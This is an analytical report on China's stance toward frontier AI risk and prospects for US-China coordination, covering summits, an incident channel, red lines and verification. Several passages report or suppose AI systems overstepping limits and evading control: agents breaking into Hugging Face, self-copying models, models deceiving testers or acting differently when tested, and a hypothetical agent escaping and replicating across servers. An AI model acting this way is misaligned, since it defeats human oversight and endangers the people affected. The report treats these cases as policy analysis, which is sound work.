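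CnAISDA serves as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, so a bid for status explains it fairly well. That does not explain TC260's working group WG9, which mainly writes standards for companies in China. Neither body is publicly known to have the power to stop a release, whereas the CAC can keep a service off the market, so the distribution of power still favours Lee's account.

Content control is a useful comparison because, like safety, it has economic costs. Sheehan told Colville that the CAC weakened its 2023 rules on generative AI because other parts of the bureaucracy objected to sacrificing the AI industry to censorship. He therefore expected light enforcement, but entrepreneurs he met at the 2024 conference told him that the regulator still tested models constantly and kept adjusting what it would allow. The Party relaxed the written rules but maintained close supervision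 despite the economic cost. No comparable supervision yet exists for loss of control.

Officials have considered at least one measure that would have lost companies customers and goodwill. In July they discussed limiting foreign access to leading Chinese models, though in October they proposed milder export rules. But they might have considered the limits to prevent misuse, keep valuable technology from rivals or gain something to bargain with, so the discussion does not favour any one explanation.

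If frontier AI safety policy follows the cycle of control and growth that Singer and Sheehan describe, officials will be most willing to support it when Chinese companies are near the lead and the economy is healthy.

### "Failure to develop is the greatest threat to security"

A saying used in Party and policy circles helps explain why officials who fear AI may still refuse to slow it down. *Bu fazhan shi zuida de bu anquan* (不发展是最大的不安全) means roughly that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. The idea is that a poor or technologically weak country can't defend itself, keep its people content or resist foreign pressure. Xi told an Asian security summit in 2014 that development was the greatest security for most countries in the region.

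The history behind the saying is familiar to most Chinese people. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* links optimism about AI to the memory of China's slow industrialisation in the era of the Opium Wars, when foreign powers defeated it. American talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology revived that memory.

Applied to AI, the saying means weighing the danger that a powerful model might escape or help a terrorist against the danger that China, without powerful models, might depend on a hostile country. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations made this comparison in 2024 when they listed slow development among AI's *anquan* risks.

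Zhong Yan, writing on the *Qiushi* website after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, accepted that loss of control was a real danger, but argued for governing AI faster during development rather than refusing to develop or use it. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, went further. He wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried Americans, and said their makers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", according to Thorbecke. He acknowledged a need for balance, but speeding up until the risks appear is a dangerous way to learn about an irreversible failure.

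The saying is strongest as an argument against China slowing down alone. If the United States slowed by the same amount, China would fall no further behind, so an official could accept the saying and still support a mutual slowdown. Salib (2026) argues similarly in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The attitude is not unique to China. In the week of the "fearmongering" reply, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China.

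### The test of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow the development of their most advanced models while the United States preserved its lead over China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

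*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports the official reply from foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun. Guo called for open and inclusive development and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. His reported remarks were narrower than the headlines implied, since he neither denied that people could lose control of AI nor ruled out a mutual slowdown.

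The harsher phrase, "Cold War script", came from the *Global Times*, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Stan's headline attributes it to "Beijing", and her article reports a response from the commerce ministry. The difference matters because a nationalist newspaper can take positions that the government has not adopted.

Two days after Guo's remarks, the *Global Times* attacked the motives of everyone in the American debate. One of Qi's experts, Ma Jihua, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Another, Li Yong, called talk of runaway AI a cover for investors' interests. Yet six days earlier, on 10 September, the same newspaper had relayed a warning from three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*). The subject was no less frightening by the time of the attack, but an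 American executive had since linked it to a plan for holding China back.

Events over the summer support this explanation. Sheehan and Zhuang note that in June and July Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies all said safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, and the government did not publicly attack them. Officials reacted after Amodei combined the idea with export controls and criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. The comparison is imperfect because his essay also attracted far more attention than the earlier statements.

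Chinese media could still print a call to slow down once the argument had passed. In October The Paper, a state outlet, interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, a foreign expert attending a governance forum near Beijing. In the interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?") (张, 2026), Miailhe says that people must slow the race and that China and the United States should agree on red lines for loss of control and malicious use. He also praises Framework 3.0 and treats China as an indispensable partner, which must have made the interview easier to publish.

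Scepticism was common outside the state media too, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that it resembled reactions in the United States. Some people doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that anyone could make a slowdown work. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post spread that week, doubted both. In the passages translated by Zhang, he writes that he feels forced into a "cruel arms race" and especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He also breaks off a hopeful description of a communist future because he fears the censors will block it.

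September's events therefore count against both the idea that Beijing is ready to join any serious safety plan and the idea that its warnings are empty. A government interested only in appearances would have had little reason to let TC260 publish such a detailed account of models deceiving their testers. Thorbecke thinks the English version of the framework was clearly meant for Western readers, but TC260 had also issued the first framework in English, and Chinese companies read the fuller Chinese text. The committee had presumably prepared the new framework long before Amodei's essay, so the release was not a reply to him. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had "more common ground" than people might assume.

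On 27 November, the *Qiushi* website republished the passage on human survival as a separate article, which suggests that its editors did not regard the original as a mistake. But jacquesthibs points out that Qing Yuan's essay did not call for slower development.

### How the explanations fit together

A government that wants to control society has good reason to fear AI that nobody controls. One clear example is Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How should we set boundaries for AI agents?") reports a lecture on 20 November in which he proposed four limits. AI may plan for itself, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not rewrite its final goals, approve its own evolution, use resources to build a cycle of expansion, or widen its own permissions.

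Fang said an agent doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. If it gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it may treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to avoid it. He blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results, for weakening constraints on how a system achieves them. Fang helped build the Party's best-known tool of information control, but his concern is close to what many Western safety researchers fear.

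A government can want status and also be concerned about AI risk. Sheehan himself wrote in 2024 that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities while remaining tied to geopolitical competition. A government that wants credit for responsible AI needs results it can point to, and foreign scrutiny might push it to turn voluntary tests into real ones.

The explanations predict different behavior when political control and safety require different things. After a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory, for example, safety would call for prompt disclosure so that other developers could look for the same fault, while an official protecting the Party's reputation might want silence. If a regulator publicly held back a Chinese model for resisting shutdown, even though the model had passed every political test, the decision would be very hard to explain without genuine concern.

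## What does the record imply for international coordination on frontier risks?

The United States and China can cooperate on some AI dangers without settling whether the other side is sincere. Agreements are most likely to last if they serve each country's interests even when the other breaks its word. By that standard, the most promising agreements cover warnings about serious AI incidents and exchanges on how to test models. Chinese scientists have also supported red lines that no AI system should cross, but officials have said much less about them. A joint slowdown has almost no support in official Chinese documents.

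### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in warning that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to study the risks together but left each country to make its own rules. Britain then commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, with a Chinese expert on its advisory panel. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign their statement. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the meetings had largely moved on from catastrophic risk. China signed the declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to.

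Talks between the US and Chinese governments began just as modestly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched. The US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. This supports Melanie Hart's complaint about the diplomats China sent. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed.

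In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a clear commitment on a catastrophic danger, but it included no procedures. Biden left office two months later, and the two governments did not hold another official dialogue on AI until September 2026.

### The 2026 summits

Four days after Donald Trump's mid-May 2026 visit to Beijing ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides had not settled what it would cover. A Fudan University centre had asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the summit could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The public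 evidence suggests that the summit produced an agreement to talk but no practical cooperation.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026) ("US treasury secretary willing to discuss 'shared risks' of AI with China"). Afterwards he said he hoped for a common understanding of the risks from runaway agents and non-state actors, including those who carry out cyberattacks, as reported in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) ("Bessent says China and US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months").

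The list from Bessent, the American treasury secretary, overlaps with the dangers in the third framework that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, had published the week before. Both were worried about agents that exceed their instructions, and both had the break-in at Hugging Face to consider. The overlap is narrow, but it concerns events that engineers can investigate.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump, by contrast, had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The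 Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

The channel remains mostly a promise. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not indicate who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

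### Did the November meeting take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is less clear whether the new dialogue also met. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But neither his public account of Shenzhen nor the official Chinese one mentions a session on those subjects. As of 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate round.

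The public record shows that the leaders kept the subject on their agenda, but not that their officials had begun the technical work. Officials may have met privately, since Bessent travelled to Shenzhen with Trump. The governments could also count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

The American and Chinese accounts differ in ways that affect what the two governments have promised.

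| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | People must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |
| Global rules | Trump opposes rules that could constrain AI | The foreign minister wants to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" |

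The September wording comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the White House and the State Council. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, although researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council's English text kept "AI". A written agreement would need to define the term, because otherwise someone could argue that an "SI incident" must involve a superhuman machine.

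The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more seriously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), contains no military pledge and attributes to Xi only a general call for human control and for closer coordination against AI's *anquan* risks.

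Xi may have made the promise even though Xinhua did not report it, because official summaries leave out a great deal. But a promise that only one side has announced is a weak basis for military planning. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. The details matter because a commander who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

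### China's preferred route

China prefers to make general rules for AI through the United Nations, where developing countries are the majority and the United States has less control over the agenda. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported a UN institution for AI. In 2024 China and the United States each backed the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, though both resolutions concerned development and civilian uses and did not set limits on frontier models. The following year the Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual global dialogue on AI governance.

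Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern development, including infrastructure, data, open-source technology and help for poorer countries, but the point on safety is still useful for coordination. It calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing AI, sharing information about threats, and emergency response mechanisms. The plan does not mention loss of control or CBRN misuse, but a channel for countries to report AI incidents to each other would fit it well.

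Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai a year later. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at the July 2026 conference. These countries may be the organisation's early members, although a partnership with China is not the same as membership.

If the membership resembles that group, the organisation could help governments buy, adapt and regulate AI, but it would have little power over the companies that train the most capable models, most of which are in the United States and China. Without American participation, a Shanghai institution could not verify an American promise, and the US government would be unlikely to let it inspect American laboratories.

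Broad membership still has advantages. A pathogen or a self-copying system could harm countries that had no part in creating it, and those countries may host data centres where a dangerous model could run. They have good reason to want a say in the rules. They could also help spread a testing standard once the leading AI countries agree on one.

The most ambitious Chinese-linked proposal comes from the World Internet Conference committee led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which proposes internationally agreed halts to dangerous experiments and deployments. The plan would need someone with the authority to order a halt and a way to tell whether the developer had complied. The Chinese government hosts the conference but has not adopted the plan.

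Foreign minister Wang Yi has presented talks with Washington as part of this wider approach, saying on 23 October 2026 that the two countries should jointly discuss rules and standards for the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). At APEC four weeks later, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral agreement therefore seems more likely if neither side has to call it the start of global regulation.

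### What scientists have already agreed

Experts have reached much more detailed agreements than governments have. They usually meet in track 2 dialogues, where nobody officially represents a government, so they can discuss a proposal without committing anyone to it.

The best-known scientific exchanges are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Western ones such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should give substantial help to people building weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its developers and regulators about whether it could do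 any of these things.

Some models may already have crossed those red lines, including those that tended to copy themselves in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A ban on every system that can copy itself would now be very difficult to apply. Participants at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai called for red lines that focus on behaviour and consider both what a system can do and what it tends to do. This approach is better because engineers can restrict a model's permissions and see whether it tries to exceed them, but it makes verification harder because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

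Between those meetings, in Venice in September 2024, the same group discussed emergencies. It proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together and make sure that countries had basic measures in place, such as registering models and setting warning thresholds. The governments' incident channel is much narrower but would serve part of the same purpose.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 concentrates on research, which it sorts into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It grew out of a conference that included scientists from China and the United States. Its contributors argue that competitors can share some safety work without losing much advantage, as rival aircraft makers do. The comparison is helpful for methods of detecting sabotage or deception. It is less convincing for research that also makes models more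 capable, because the safety information aircraft makers share rarely improves a rival's military aircraft.

### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives Chinese experts a more formal way to meet foreign counterparts. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to concerns among a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The group gained standing at home by joining international statements and attending the Bletchley summit. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, members looked for a Chinese equivalent that would suit the country's politics and launched CnAISDA alongside the Paris summit in February 2025.

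CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is at the centre, and the association's address and telephone number are there. This arrangement spared the government from choosing one institution to lead, but it means a foreign official who calls CnAISDA may not reach anyone who can make a decision.

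Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), reverses the order. The Chinese name also describes a research network, which is more modest than the national institute that foreigners might expect.

When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in mid-2025, it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models, although several of its members did. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship was unclear. The researchers thought officials backed it largely because they wanted China to take part in global discussions.

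The China Center for Information Industry Development, a CnAISDA member under the industry ministry, could complicate the network's work with Americans because it provided services to the military industry. It had little connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may have joined to handle administration or to represent industrial development. An American laboratory might reasonably hesitate to send it a detailed test of an AI model's hacking ability. CnAISDA could reduce this problem by letting particular members, instead of the whole network, take part in sensitive exchanges.

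Its existence is nevertheless encouraging. The founders brought ideas about catastrophic risk into a Chinese institution without a treaty. Beijing also accepted a forum outside the UN, so its preference for the UN evidently doesn't rule out talks elsewhere.

### Which agreements look possible?

An agreement needs support on both sides, and it must hold even when each suspects the other of cheating. In the table, "trust needed" means how badly a country would suffer if it kept its promise while the other secretly broke it. The ratings are rough judgements based on the Chinese record.

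| Possible agreement | Support in Chinese documents | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Strong, from the Politburo to TC260 | Low |
| Shared evaluation methods | Strong among technical bodies | Low to moderate |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Strong, in Xi's own commitment | Low to moderate, though nobody can verify it |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Strong in TC260's frameworks, weaker in leaders' speeches | Moderate |
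| Red lines for AI systems | Strong among scientists, tentative among officials | High |
| A slowdown | Almost none in official texts | Very high |

**Incident notification.** Suppose an agent escapes from a Chinese company's test environment and starts copying itself through servers in the United States. American investigators would see an intrusion from China and might suspect the Ministry of State Security. A quick message from Beijing could identify the model, list the addresses it was using, explain how to block it, and keep the Americans from mistaking an accident for an attack. If Beijing stayed silent, Washington would be no worse off than it is without a notification channel.

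Getting news of an incident to the channel is difficult because a company must recognise the incident and tell a regulator, who must then persuade someone senior to tell a foreign rival. Under TC260's emergency guide, a model that had copied itself without yet doing damage might receive a low rating, so the company might not tell a regulator. The governments would do better to agree on triggers for notification, such as unauthorised copying or entry into an outside system, that apply whether or not damage has followed.

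A direct line also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Political disputes would be less likely to disrupt an AI channel run by technical staff, with regular practice messages, than one that depended on ministers.

China has a practical interest in shared evaluation methods, since an official whose centre helped to draft Framework 3.0 has admitted that the country still lacks some of the tests it needs. Americans need better tests too. The two sides could begin by running the same test on the same open-weight model and comparing results, which would reveal differences in method without requiring either to share a secret model.

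Tests for biology and hacking are more sensitive to share, since a good test may reveal which skills a dangerous model needs. Experts could share how they design a test, how they prevent a model from recognising it and how they interpret the score, while keeping the hazardous questions private. They would also need to agree on what they are testing for, since Chinese evaluators have often treated weapons knowledge as a problem of harmful content.

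China and the United States each have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, so their 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons does not depend heavily on trust. Verification is almost impossible because neither side would let the other examine its command systems. The promise would be hardest to keep if one government believed its rival could strike too quickly for people to respond. Officials could make the promise more specific by stating which decisions a person must make and ruling out automatic launch if communications fail.

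Bessent's version for conventional forces is much more demanding. A faster weapon may win a battle, so a country that keeps people involved in every decision could lose to one that cheats. Chen Yixin expects better algorithms to decide who holds the initiative in war, which suggests how hard that restraint would be for Beijing. The nuclear promise is a better place to start than a general rule for "major" military actions, because both sides would dispute what counts as "major".

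**Dangerous capabilities and non-state actors.** Neither government wants terrorists to make a pathogen with AI. Both could require developers to test for CBRN misuse, monitor suspicious use and protect the weights of their most dangerous models. Most of this work is domestic, and each side would have reason to do it anyway. But some trust is necessary, because a careless model release in one country could undo the other's precautions.

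Open-weight models are the hardest issue for coordination. Chinese leaders promote them, while Bessent has complained that people are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. A ban on open weights would require China to give up much of its commercial strategy. A narrower agreement to test models for biological and cyber misuse before releasing their weights would be fairer, and DeepSeek has shown that a Chinese company can do something similar. Cyber misuse would remain more contentious than biological misuse, because governments hack each other and sometimes rely on private hackers.

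The scientists have gone much further than their governments on red lines. TC260 proposes only to study common norms for catastrophic risk. Chinese companies and laboratories have drawn up their own red lines, but no binding rule makes them stop at one, so an international agreement on red lines would commit Beijing to more than it requires at home. The same is true of Washington, where Trump opposes new guardrails. A useful first agreement could cover one behaviour, such as giving an AI system the means to copy itself to outside servers without approval, and leave the harder question of dangerous capabilities until tests improve.

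Some Chinese experts have privately expressed interest in a slowdown, but no official document does. The argument that failure to develop is the greatest threat is still compatible with a mutual pause. A country that kept to a slowdown while the other cheated could lose a great deal, since a few secret months of training might produce a lasting advantage. The prospects for a slowdown depend mainly on whether the two governments first learn to verify smaller promises, or suffer a disaster that makes delaying an agreement seem worse than accepting that risk.

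### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) offers a strategy for the easier items on this list. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for the sake of its own national security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information that helps both do this better.

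Experts would share warnings about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. Governments would handle sensitive matters, and unofficial "track 2" dialogues would cover the rest. Sheehan wants both sides to prefer methods that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He also thinks Americans could learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its censorship.

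Sheehan argues that technical conversations reveal how well officials understand a risk and whether they have worked on it. These conversations do not require either side to believe the other's promises. An official who can explain why a shutdown test failed is more convincing than one who repeats that AI must remain under human control. People who think Chinese safety talk is empty could use the conversations to find out whether they are right.

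An example with invented numbers shows how parallel action could work and where it would fail. Suppose a precaution imposes a burden of 60 units on the country that adopts it and reduces expected losses by 40 units each in the United States and China. Each cell gives the net result for the United States first, then China.

| | China adopts the precaution | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts it** | +20, +20 | −20, +40 |
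| **United States does not** | +40, −20 | 0, 0 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both are better off if both adopt the precaution than if neither does, but each does better by leaving it to the other. If their governments consider only their own interests, neither will adopt it.

Now suppose the two sides share their methods, and the cost of the precaution falls from 60 to 35. Each country gains 40 at home from its own precaution, so adopting it is worthwhile whatever the other does. The best argument for Sheehan's approach is that information can lead a selfish government to choose a precaution it would otherwise reject. Shared tests and warnings could plausibly have this effect.

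Better information about testing would do little to make a slowdown more acceptable, because the main drawback is the advantage a country gives up to its rival. For such measures, governments need promises that depend on each other and a way to verify them. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach might not be enough as the technology develops, and he treats binding agreements as a possible bonus. The danger is that governments could settle for modest talks instead of preparing for stronger ones. Researchers should work on verification now, even if diplomats have no immediate use for it.

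Talks could also convince China and the United States that they had to race ahead, if either discovered that the other's companies did very little testing. But ignorance has a similar effect, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions tend to assume the worst.

### Chips, verification and reluctance in Washington

Sheehan insists that the AI dialogue must not become a place where China offers safety in return for looser American chip controls. A reluctant concession would be unlikely to produce serious safety work, and he thinks the Americans should walk away if such a trade is all Chinese officials want.

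The governments have made this separation harder. China's commerce ministry said that the New York session took place within the existing mechanism for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He are therefore responsible for AI risks as well as tariffs. Both men are senior enough to get decisions made, but neither is a technical expert, and negotiators who trade concessions on tariffs will find it difficult not to do the same with AI risks. A separate working group of evaluators and security specialists could report to them without becoming part of the trade negotiations.

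Export controls will affect the talks even if they aren't on the agenda. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs could test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators argued before the Washington summit that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

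Americans have a reasonable case for export controls on chips, which may delay dangerous capabilities in a country whose government they distrust. Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. To Beijing, the controls make American safety proposals look like an attempt to keep China in second place. Washington could keep the controls and still share incident warnings, because neither side would have to accept the other's trade policy to do so. It could not easily tighten the controls while asking China to slow down.

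Verification is a technical problem as well as a political one. Satellites can find a large data centre, and inspectors could count its chips, but neither method shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need records or equipment inside the building, where companies keep their most valuable secrets. A government might also hide training in smaller centres or make progress through better algorithms that need fewer chips. The two sides could test possible methods on older models first, when exposing a secret would do less harm.

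American reluctance deserves as much weight as Chinese reluctance. Trump has resisted both new guardrails and global rules, and Bessent has said that AI companies can slow down whenever they like, leaving the decision to them. Chinese officials still have no assurance that an agreement would bind American laboratories or survive a change of president, which the Geneva talks did not. Americans still have no assurance that a Chinese regulator would report an embarrassing failure.

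Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could usefully announce which offices will send and receive AI alerts, what kinds of incident will trigger an alert, and when the first practice message will take place. Neither country would have to give up chips or delay models to do this.
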